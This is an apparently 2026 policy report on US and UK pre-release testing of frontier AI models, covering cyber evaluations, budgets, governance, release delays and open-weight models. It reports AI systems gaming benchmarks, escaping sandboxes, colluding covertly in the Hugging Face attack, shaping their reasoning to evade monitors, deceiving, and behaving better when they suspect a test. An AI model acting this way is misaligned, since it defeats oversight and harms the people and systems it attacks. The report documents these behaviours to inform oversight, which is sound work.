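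Testers also compare a new model with what attackers already have. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. CAISI also checked claims made by Z.ai, the model's developer. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model scored well below Opus 4.6 on a test CAISI wrote. Z.ai had published no results for hacking or safeguards.

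### Two published evaluations

The British institute tested Mythos Preview in April 2026 on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system to retrieve hidden text, and on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on that network takes 32 steps from first look to full takeover, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos solved 73% of the expert-level challenges. No model could solve challenges at that level before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to complete the whole network attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

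The simulated network had no defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore wrote that it could not say whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems.

In July the British and American testers jointly assessed Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Customers could already use K3, but Moonshot did not plan to publish the weights until later that month. In the same network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts. On ExploitBench it never reached the most serious stage, running its own code on the target, while the best models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws. UK AISI and CAISI warn in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that their rating of K3's overall hacking ability rests on that one benchmark.

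The testers published these results four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. A warning is useful at that point, but neither agency had any power over the release.

### Why a clean result is weak evidence

If a model breaks into a network during a test, testers know it can, but if it fails, they can't be sure whether it lacks the ability or they ran the test badly. A capable model can also fail by chance. One that succeeds in one attempt in 20 has a 60% chance of failing ten test runs in a row, but someone who runs it 100 times is almost certain to succeed at least once.

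Small choices in testing also change scores. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics when CAISI left out a short instruction on formatting answers. Two CAISI reports from July give the same model 21% and 24% on ExploitBench. The spending limit can matter too, as Mythos was still improving when it reached the limit UK AISI had set for each attempt.

Some errors make a model look more capable than it is. When CAISI read the records of earlier tests, it found that GPT-5 had sometimes solved a challenge by looking up the answer online.

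Developers also keep changing their models. About a month after the first British test, the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that this version completed the network attack in six of ten attempts and solved a second simulation that the first version had never finished. Anyone who had relied on the April result to rule out the second kind of attack would have been wrong by mid-May.

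The version tested before release can also be more capable than the one released. The evaluator METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released, according to thezvi.

New scaffolding has a similar effect. Scaffolding is the software around a model, such as its tools and memory, or a system that lets many copies share work. Customers can build their own after launch, and no tester can try every combination in advance.

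The tests are becoming too easy. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months. It cut the estimate to 4.7 months in February, and the next models beat even that faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. By May two models were solving nearly all of the longest tasks in one of the institute's test sets, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported. Once models score close to 100%, the test can't show which is more dangerous or by how much.

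### Models that suspect a test

Some tests measure how a model behaves, for instance whether it stays within the limits its users set. These tests are less informative if the model can detect that it is being tested. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised its tests and then behaved "unusually well", according to Tangermann's *Anthropic Safety Researchers Run Into Trouble*.

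Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

That makes it harder to interpret one of the most encouraging results in the same release. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The drop may be a real improvement, but some of it could come from the model guessing that it is being watched.

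Better disguised tests would help, but clues that reveal a test are hard to remove. AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox on its own research platform, and despite precautions the agent worked out which organisation was running it. Researchers can also look in a model's internal activity for signs that it suspects a test without saying so, but an outside tester may not get the access this requires.

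A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters less for tests of ability, since a model that builds a working exploit has shown that it can. The worry there is that a model will deliberately do badly, which is called sandbagging. Anthropic said its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 had found no case of this. But an outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw to read files outside its sandbox, a good example of what a second team can find. Anthropic rated the incident as minor.

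### CAISI's money and staff

CAISI has received $10 million a year for three years in a row. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts that at about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British budget at a little under six times CAISI's and adds that the British institute has more than three times the staff.

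By May 2026, 27 months after its launch as the US AI Safety Institute, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about 18 a year. Anthropic announced new top models on 7 April, 9 June, 1 September and 9 November, roughly one every ten weeks. At that pace, the five developers with CAISI agreements would together produce about 25 top models a year, not counting smaller models, updates or Chinese releases.

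Thorough work is also expensive. In six days, METR used about $400,000 of computing credits, equal to 4% of CAISI's annual budget, to investigate a single incident at OpenAI. OpenAI supplied the credits for free. A government tester that relied on such donations would depend on the companies it was checking.

Representative Jay Obernolte, whose bill would give CAISI a permanent legal basis and $20 million a year, thinks it needs closer to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, agreed at a July hearing that CAISI could use more and said the experts it needs can easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The NSA's classified testing adds to what the government can do, but outsiders can't judge the quality of that testing.

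### Who CAISI answers to

Chris Fall, who took over as director of CAISI after the White House pushed out Collin Burns, resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). As of November the centre still had no permanent director.

In June, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing internally. Its assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, still came out in July, and they mention American models only for comparison. By November, CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press.

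That autumn the Commerce Department's centre became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported in October that three of the centre's senior officials would start answering to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department for the change. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

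Critics fear that the White House could change or bury findings to please the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring CAISI prominence and perhaps money. Events in June give the second view some support, because tests are of limited use if officials don't consult them. Transformer reported that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before officials forced it offline, but that its results had little influence on the decision.

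The British case suggests that closeness to government is not a problem in itself. The UK institute sits inside a ministry, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. But it publishes many of its results, so outsiders can compare them with what ministers and companies claim. Developers also credit it in their safety documents. Transformer notes that those for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. Without published reports from CAISI, nobody outside government can tell whether it missed those weaknesses or found them and didn't disclose them.

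### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, to work on a hacking benchmark. OpenAI meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the benchmark was scored so that they could cheat.

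Staff from METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behavior while working at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI said it did not intend for production. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol with its hacking filters turned off for the test.

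No release gate would have stopped the research model, because OpenAI wasn't going to release it. The executive order counts its early-access window back from a planned release date, which a model like this doesn't have.

Government testers had examined GPT-5.6, and OpenAI launched it to the public on 9 July, two days before the attack on Hugging Face escalated. Those tests did not prevent Sol's part in the break-in, but the public version might have behaved differently, since METR thinks the filters missing in the attack would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. Testing one agent at a time would also have missed much of the danger, because METR found that the group reached goals that single agents of similar ability probably could not have.

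There had been earlier signs. OpenAI has said that agents were using unapproved message boards during training from May onwards. An outside body told of this at the time would have had up to two months to ask questions.

Testing also has risks, since the break-in began inside a safety test. UK AISI has reported "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, according to IT Pro. A government that tests more models for hacking ability needs to contain them at least as carefully as the developers do.

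### Models that never leave the building

Even without an accident, a model can have large effects before launch. METR spent 11 weeks studying how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. It estimates that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast as before, and that AI now accounts for most of the speed-up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the models responsible were unreleased. Staff using the strongest one said it made them about 12 times as productive, though people tend to judge such gains poorly.

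One of those models finished training in August or September, and a variant of it was released as Mythos 5.2 in November. A newer model was still internal then. A review timed to the November launch would have come weeks after a closely related model became available inside the company.

Before its release, a model can be stolen, misbehave on the company's own network, and speed up work on its successors. The cryptographic discoveries that alarmed the NSA also came from unreleased models. Holding back a release affects none of this. The delay could make matters worse if the company keeps using the model internally while its customers, including those who defend networks, wait.

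Developers set themselves limits for this stage, but the limits are hard to apply. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. According to thezvi, Anthropic said in an updated stock-market filing the day after it launched Mythos 5.2 that it had met its threshold for AI-driven research, based on the progress it expected.

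METR's work shows that outsiders can examine a company during development, but only on the company's terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check but argued that the details would help others go faster, in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Government reviewers with security clearances could read such material without publishing it, which would give them an advantage over a private evaluator.

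The administration has left this stage mostly to the companies. Besides hiring the auditors they promised under its accord, they are to announce a process for monitoring their models' behaviour by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal controls in place a month later, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The administration has not said how it will check that they comply. Some bills in Congress would extend legal duties to internal use.

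### Which risks suit a release gate

Review before release works best for dangerous abilities that the model already has, that testers can measure in days, and that strangers could use as soon as the model goes on sale. Building exploits is one such ability, and helping to design a pathogen is another, though that takes longer to measure. Review also works well for safeguards, because a developer can still repair a weak filter before anyone outside the company relies on it.

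Theft, training accidents and the use of AI to build better AI require oversight during development. Reviewers would regularly need to see security arrangements, records of odd behaviour and plans for internal use, whether or not a launch is near.

Other problems appear only when many people use a model. Amazon, for example, got past some of Fable 5's safeguards within two days of launch, despite the testing beforehand. For hosted models, regulators can use incident reports, new tests after major updates and the power to restrict access. METR also wants companies to log cases of misbehaving agents and let independent researchers investigate the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

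For a hosted model, a short check before launch followed by repeated tests is therefore probably a better use of scarce testers than one long review. Open-weight models cannot be recalled once published, so testers should put most of their effort in before release.

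## Have later models gone through review, and has it slowed them?

At least one later model has gone through review. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to American officials before launching it on 3 September 2026, and says they asked for no changes. For most other major models since July, public statements don't establish whether US agencies tested them before launch. The clearest government-caused delays date from June, and companies themselves chose the longest known delays since then.

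### GPT-6 Astra

Astra was the first major OpenAI launch after the White House finished its framework, and the first model that OpenAI rated "critical" for cyber risk. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra needed 29 hours to build a working attack on a widely used browser from previously unknown flaws. Experts then noticed that the test copy of the browser lacked some normal protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to make the attack work on the official version.

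The known delay to Astra began with OpenAI's own decisions. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, to improve isolation and monitoring. According to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, the company concluded in August that Astra might reach the critical level and slowed the release to add safety testing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the biggest on 28 August.

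OpenAI used the time to strengthen the model's safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model given a very hard task can attack the surrounding security systems to get the answer. With its production safeguards off, Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra never did. OpenAI later cautioned that passing such tests doesn't prove the model is reliable elsewhere.

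The government reviewed the model during the same period. Altman confirmed this in an interview for Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) and said the process was voluntary, "But we of course did it." OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that officials had not identified anything the company needed to change, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). Neither man said how long the review took. An ninh Thủ đô's *OpenAI tạm dừng phát triển mô hình AI mới*, a Vietnamese news report from August, lists work with US agencies to test Astra among OpenAI's measures during its pause. If the agencies began only then, they had the model for about four weeks at most.

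The review probably added little or nothing to Astra's delay. OpenAI was already holding it back until its safeguards were ready, and nobody has reported that officials asked for more time.

Brockman's statement is harder to interpret. The safeguards may simply have been good, or officials may have raised their concerns in August, while OpenAI was still working on them. The testers may also have had too little time to find problems, which UK AISI's experience makes plausible. The institute found that Astra could control the wording of its written reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. This control could help Astra evade monitors that read its reasoning, but the institute ran out of time before it could test whether Astra does so during long tasks. OpenAI published the finding and launched the model, as an advisory review is meant to allow.

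The review of GPT-5.6 had gone differently. According to Mint's *Sam Altman reveals OpenAI modified ChatGPT-5.6 after US government testing*, Altman said then that testers would find a problem and OpenAI would either fix it or argue that the behaviour was good. He predicted that the next review would be smoother, and he and Brockman say it was. The Next Web warns against treating the result as clearance: "No approval was withheld because none was on offer." That is legally correct, but Altman's "of course" suggests that OpenAI did not seriously consider skipping the review.

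### Major releases since July

| Model | Release | Did the US government see it first? | Length of US review | Changes from it | How access widened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 9 July | Yes | Not stated; the limited preview lasted 13 days | "Many", not specified | About 20 partners, then everyone |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July | Not stated; CAISI and UK AISI tested it once customers could use it | Not stated | Not stated | Hosted first, with the weights planned for later that month |
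| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1 September | Probably | Not stated | Not stated | Mythos went only to approved partners, at first all American |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September | Yes | Not stated | None, according to Brockman | Selected organisations, then paying customers |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna (OpenAI) | 22 September | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Planned for October, then cancelled | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Never released |
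| Gemini 4 (Google) | October | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | October | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November | Not stated; UK AISI tested it | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | 9 November | Not stated; UK AISI tested the underlying model | Not stated | Not stated | Fable for the public, Mythos mainly for verified organisations |
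| Grok 4.8 (xAI) | Still unreleased on 10 November | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

A model marked "not stated" may still have been reviewed, since no US rule requires companies to disclose reviews. Google DeepMind and xAI, for example, have testing agreements with CAISI. Anthropic's September models are marked "probably" because the company promised early access in June and the White House asked to test new models before the British did, which would make little sense if American agencies weren't testing them. Meta's models are harder to guess about, since the company has no announced agreement with CAISI.

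OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna 19 days after Astra as cheaper alternatives and rated both "high" for cyber risk, one level below "critical". Nobody outside the government knows whether the NSA's secret threshold covers models of that strength. If it doesn't, developers can release their most widely used models without government review and still comply fully.

The table also leaves out any model that officials stopped before the public heard of it, such as the unnamed ones in VandeHei's account of the NSA. If that account is right, the public record understates how much review has slowed developers.

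### The argument that review slows developers

The strongest version of the argument is that models go out of date quickly, so each week of delay before launch takes up a large part of the time a model has to earn back its cost. Anthropic, for example, replaced Fable 5.1 after ten weeks. A company that can't predict when officials will finish a review also can't safely book computing power, promise customers a date or plan the next launch.

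Restricting access to a model also hurts defenders who would use it. When OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6, it objected that the process "keeps the best tools" from the users and businesses that need them, DW reported.

Small firms are less able to afford review. OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington during the GPT-5.6 tests, which a small developer could hardly afford. A start-up with a year's cash would spend about a twelfth of it during a 30-day wait, before earning anything from the new model. According to Axios, critics also say that OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for some regulation could help the leading laboratories and make it harder for smaller rivals to keep up.

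On 26 June, the day OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, officials were also keeping Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market. For five days, the public could not use either company's newest model. This could happen again, because the Commerce Department kept its power to do the same.

Few small firms train models powerful enough for Executive Order 14409 to cover, so review affects most of them only as customers of the firms that do.

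For defenders, the developer's own restrictions probably matter more than the review. Security staff use proof-of-concept exploits to check whether a flaw is serious. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build one with its ordinary safeguards and 92% with the access that OpenAI grants to vetted defenders. A hospital's security team outside the small group of first testers would have gained little if officials had finished the review a week sooner.

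Developers loosen such restrictions over time. Help Net Security reported that Anthropic blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. But the government caused some of these restrictions, since Anthropic added the stricter filter on Fable 5 in July to get the model back on sale.

### What the delays add up to

Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, from 12 June to 1 July. Anthropic replaced it 84 days after launch, so it was offline for 23% of its time as the company's newest public model.

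GPT-5.6 came out 13 days late. If it had launched as planned on 26 June, it would have had 69 days before Astra arrived, so it lost about 19% of that time. The government may not have caused all of the delay, because Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI planned two more weeks of human testing before the full launch. If OpenAI would have done this testing anyway, the limited preview caused almost none of the delay. But OpenAI originally planned to launch to everyone on 26 June, which suggests that it added the testing to make use of the wait and that the government caused the whole delay.

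Releases have not obviously become rarer since. Anthropic announced top models 63, 84 and 69 days apart this year, and the 84-day gap includes the June ban. OpenAI launched Astra 56 days after GPT-5.6. Anthropic, Meta and Google also updated leading models the same week as Astra, according to Fried. This is only weak evidence that review hasn't slowed releases, because AI tools are speeding up research and the gaps might have shrunk without review.

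### A 30-day review in a ten-week cycle

The cost of a review depends mostly on when it starts. Suppose a developer needs T days for its own final tests and safeguards. Officials get the model s days into that period and take R days, and the developer waits for both to finish. The extra delay is

s + R − T days, or zero if that is negative.

Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 came out 69 days apart. If a 30-day review starts only after the company finishes its own tests, it delays the launch by 30 days, or 43% of that gap. It causes no delay if it starts on the same day as company tests that last at least 30 days. If the tests take 42 days and officials get the model halfway through, the review ends on day 51 and delays the launch by 9 days, or 13% of the gap.

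If a company keeps developing its next model while it waits, and officials review every model for the same 30 days, each model reaches the public a month later but new ones still arrive every ten weeks, so developers lose only one month in total. They lose 43% of a model's time on the market only if officials delay that model and not its successor, or if rivals launch without waiting.

The evidence is mixed on whether review happens during development or near its end. Agencies apparently worked on Astra while OpenAI was still improving the safeguards. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that UK AISI's work on its biological safeguards was continuous and not tied to a single launch. But American officials have encouraged companies to submit versions close to the final one, which pushes review towards the end of development.

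### Delays the companies chose

Companies have delayed their own releases for longer than the government is publicly known to have delayed them. On 28 September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The model had missed the company's standard for "staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was also more prone to deception than earlier models (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

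The order's process might well have let GPT-6.1 Astra through, because it selects models by their hacking ability and this model failed on its behavior. Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it.

Anthropic announced its own pause on 30 November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining by six weeks, from November to January, and had paused general release of new frontier models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on its successors. Amodei said that no safety incident caused the delay, but that "costly delays" had followed in launching models inside and outside the company. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for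 a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety-related work and will extend the pause if it isn't satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continue.

Six weeks is longer than the 30-day window, the 19 days Fable 5 spent offline or the 13 days GPT-5.6 waited. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares nonetheless rose on the news. One day's trading proves little, but it doesn't suggest that investors think a delay of weeks would be ruinous.

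These comparisons favour review only up to a point. A company chooses when its own pause starts and ends, while a government delay can come just before a launch. Pausing training postpones the next model and everything built on it, whereas a review before release postpones only the public's access. The pauses may not be entirely voluntary, since a company that holds a model back first avoids the risk of a ban like the one in June. Grande (2026) reported that on 30 November the leaders of both companies cited their own pauses as they called for tighter guardrails, so the pauses also serve a political purpose.

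### What data would settle it

Four dates for each model would show most of what review costs:

- when the developer finished its own tests and safeguards;
- when officials first got the model;
- when they delivered their findings, with a count of the changes they asked for;
- when trusted partners, and then the public, got access.

The review delays release only if officials finish after the developer does. The delay is then the time between the first date and the third, plus any time the developer needs to make the changes.

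Developers could print these dates in the safety documents they already publish without revealing anything about the secret tests. The administration could release the median review time and the number of models it asked companies to hold back, without naming any of them. Figures for models that nobody reviewed, perhaps including GPT-6 Sol and Luna, would provide an imperfect comparison, because weaker models also need less testing by their developers.

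Measuring the effect on defenders requires separate figures for how many flaws the early partners fixed during the wait and how many security teams asked for access and didn't get it. Without the second figure, nobody can tell whether a staged release protects more organisations than it leaves exposed.

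## Does review push other countries toward sovereign and open-weight models?

Critics of American control also worry about customers abroad, who can take their business elsewhere. Their argument has four steps:

1. A US order can cut foreign users off from an American model within hours.
2. Foreign governments and companies therefore want sovereign AI, meaning systems they can run without depending on another country.
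3. They pay for models of their own or adopt open-weight ones, many of them Chinese.
4. US review then covers a shrinking share of the AI that people use.

The events of June 2026 showed that such a cut-off can happen, and politicians abroad reacted strongly. But Chinese open-weight models had already spread widely by then, probably because they are cheap. The White House also reportedly chose to exclude open-weight models from its review.

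### What a US order can switch off

Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide within hours of the Commerce Department's letter, and many European politicians called this a "kill switch" aimed at them. Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, rejects that reading in *The Anthropic episode*. According to press reports, officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone, including Americans. Export control was the strongest tool available to them, and it separates people by nationality. In the 1990s, Washington similarly restricted exports of strong encryption but not its domestic use.

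Christakis is probably right about the motive, but foreign customers have to plan for what Washington can do, whatever its reasons. He accepts that one government's decision made a leading model unavailable worldwide at short notice. Nationality is also a crude basis for restricting access. The order cut off a French engineer defending a hospital but did not mention American criminals.

The damage had limits. Anthropic's other models kept running, so customers lost the best model but not the whole service.

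### Reactions abroad

In France, the order drew similar reactions from politicians who usually disagree. Jordan Bardella, on the far right, urged support for the French developer Mistral. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the far left, talked of "a digital colony of the U.S.", and the former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity that others can switch off. Geert Wilders in the Netherlands also called for AI sovereignty, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and called the episode a further reason to strengthen Europe's technological sovereignty.

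Most of these reactions concerned the ban, not testing. *Dependence Day?* (2026), a note published three days after the order by the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, connected the two. It cited Executive Order 14409, which requests early access, as a sign that Washington's idea of digital sovereignty had come to resemble Beijing's.

No European government appears to have publicly committed funds to a model because of the June order. Szczepanski (2026) notes in *Fable 5* that the Commission presented a package on technological sovereignty days before the ban, so the package cannot have been a response to it. She argues that Europe has plenty of plans but lacks technological results.

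European researchers disagreed about what to do. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wants Europe to build and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't match Mythos or Fable, and would secure access to them through contracts tied to data-centre investment and backed by credible trade threats. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said that Mistral had "fallen far behind" over two years and that Europe lacks the data centres and power to catch up.

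The Next Web (2026) reported that by 25 June the Commission had held talks with the White House about access to Anthropic's models. It had to negotiate with the US government because Anthropic could not restore access by itself.

There is much less public evidence from other regions. In Canada, the clearest sign of harm is the lawsuit by Legion LegalTech, the Californian company whose Canadian developers lost access. In Japan, Hamamoto (2026), in *When AI Models Become Subject to Export Controls*, repeated a lawyer's advice to use several models and plan for the sudden loss of one, though Hamamoto's firm sells export-compliance services and benefits from such worries. Public signs of a policy change in India or the Gulf are hard to find. Sovereign AI programmes in these countries in any case predate the order. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released its open Falcon models in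 2023, India approved a national AI mission in March 2024, and Canada announced a sovereign computing strategy in December 2024.

In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies with foreign staff to find every internal tool that calls a frontier model, check which foreign nationals can reach it, and be ready to reroute the work. A company can reroute it to a second American supplier or an older Claude model, so preparing for another cut-off doesn't have to mean leaving American AI.

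### Why open-weight models were already spreading

Alibaba's Qwen models had passed a billion downloads on Hugging Face by March 2026, three months before the ban, according to the newsletter Technically. In February they had 153.6 million downloads, more than the next eight competitors combined. The ATOM project, which tracks open models, found that about 70% of the new models developers built on existing ones between late 2023 and March 2026 used Qwen as their base. The share built on Meta's Llama fell from about 40% to about 10%.

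Chinese open-weight models also handle most of the text that passes through OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to many models. Download counts and OpenRouter data somewhat overstate the shift. Automated systems download the same files repeatedly, and OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around, so its figures miss ordinary ChatGPT users and most large corporate contracts.

American companies use Chinese models too, and fear of a ban on foreign users doesn't explain their choices. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the coding company Cursor used Kimi, Moonshot's model, to help build its agent, and that the delivery company DoorDash gives Kimi lower-level work. The American laboratory Thinking Machines used Kimi to generate early training data for its own model.

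Cost probably pushes other countries toward sovereign and open-weight models. In November the Israeli company A Security had seven models attack web applications in which it had planted flaws. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them per run, more than any other model, at $0.81 per confirmed flaw. The closed models cost $9.54 to $31.85 per confirmed flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* cautions that these figures leave out part of the cost of a full scan. The test included no Anthropic models.

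The June ban may have sped up a shift already under way. Showing this would require comparing which models foreign customers used before and after June, and no such figures seem to be public.

### Open weights and independence

A government that has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep running it whatever Washington or Beijing decides. The weights take up 1.4 terabytes, and anyone can copy them and use them on machines with no internet connection, as Forkast notes. But the government still needs at least eight chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the weights, and most such chips are American designs that Washington already controls. The shortage of data centres and power that Geiping described would hold back foreign models as well as European ones.

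Users also can't count on the next version having open weights. In June Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned against relying on companies to keep releasing them. Five months later Alibaba launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, with closed weights, unlike earlier Qwen flagships (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Alibaba promised smaller open-weight Qwen4 models "soon" but gave no date (TecAdmin, *Qwen4-Max Released*). A European company that wants Alibaba's best model now has to rent it from Alibaba, replacing an American supplier with a Chinese one.

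Some buyers will not want that. Stan reports that in October the Canadian developer Cohere, a competitor, said an open Qwen model had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test.

Chinese developers are also starting to limit what their models can do. Alibaba says it removed material meant to improve attack skills from Qwen4-Max's training data but kept material for finding and fixing flaws. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, it said it had limited the model's hacking ability because it did not want its open weights to push forward "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

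Moonshot tested the effect of its cuts to the model's hacking skills by comparing the released version with one trained without them. On its in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released one 81%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The released model still did far better than K3, which came out three months earlier and solved 33.3%. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which people can also download, scored 85.7%, so Moonshot's cuts denied attackers little that they couldn't get from DeepSeek.

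Removing the data probably protects for longer than training a model to refuse, because a user who wants the skill back has to supply the missing material and pay for more training, though a state intelligence service could afford that.

China may impose its own limits. In October it proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting tools that help find software flaws. If officials applied such rules to published weights, China could limit which models foreigners can download, much as the US limited which models they could use online.

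### Who decided that review should cover less

The White House shares responsibility with foreign customers for shrinking the reach of US review, because its framework reportedly exempts open models. *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, in The Straits Times, reports that the exemption covers Chinese models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) report that it covers American ones too. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relays American press reports, adds that an exempt model could face review later if its abilities jumped.

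Share of use is also a poor measure of whether review works. The executive order targets models with unusual hacking ability, and the strongest of these are still closed American ones. Review would lose some of its value if anyone could download a model as good at breaking into networks as the ones reviewers are holding back, but not if a million people switched to Qwen to summarise their email.

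### How far behind open-weight models are

On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind closed models, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. Raschka measured the gap as the time since a publicly available closed model first scored as high on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to score as high as Kimi. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and by this method it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The earlier open-weight flagships he lists were 71 to 130 days behind when they came out.

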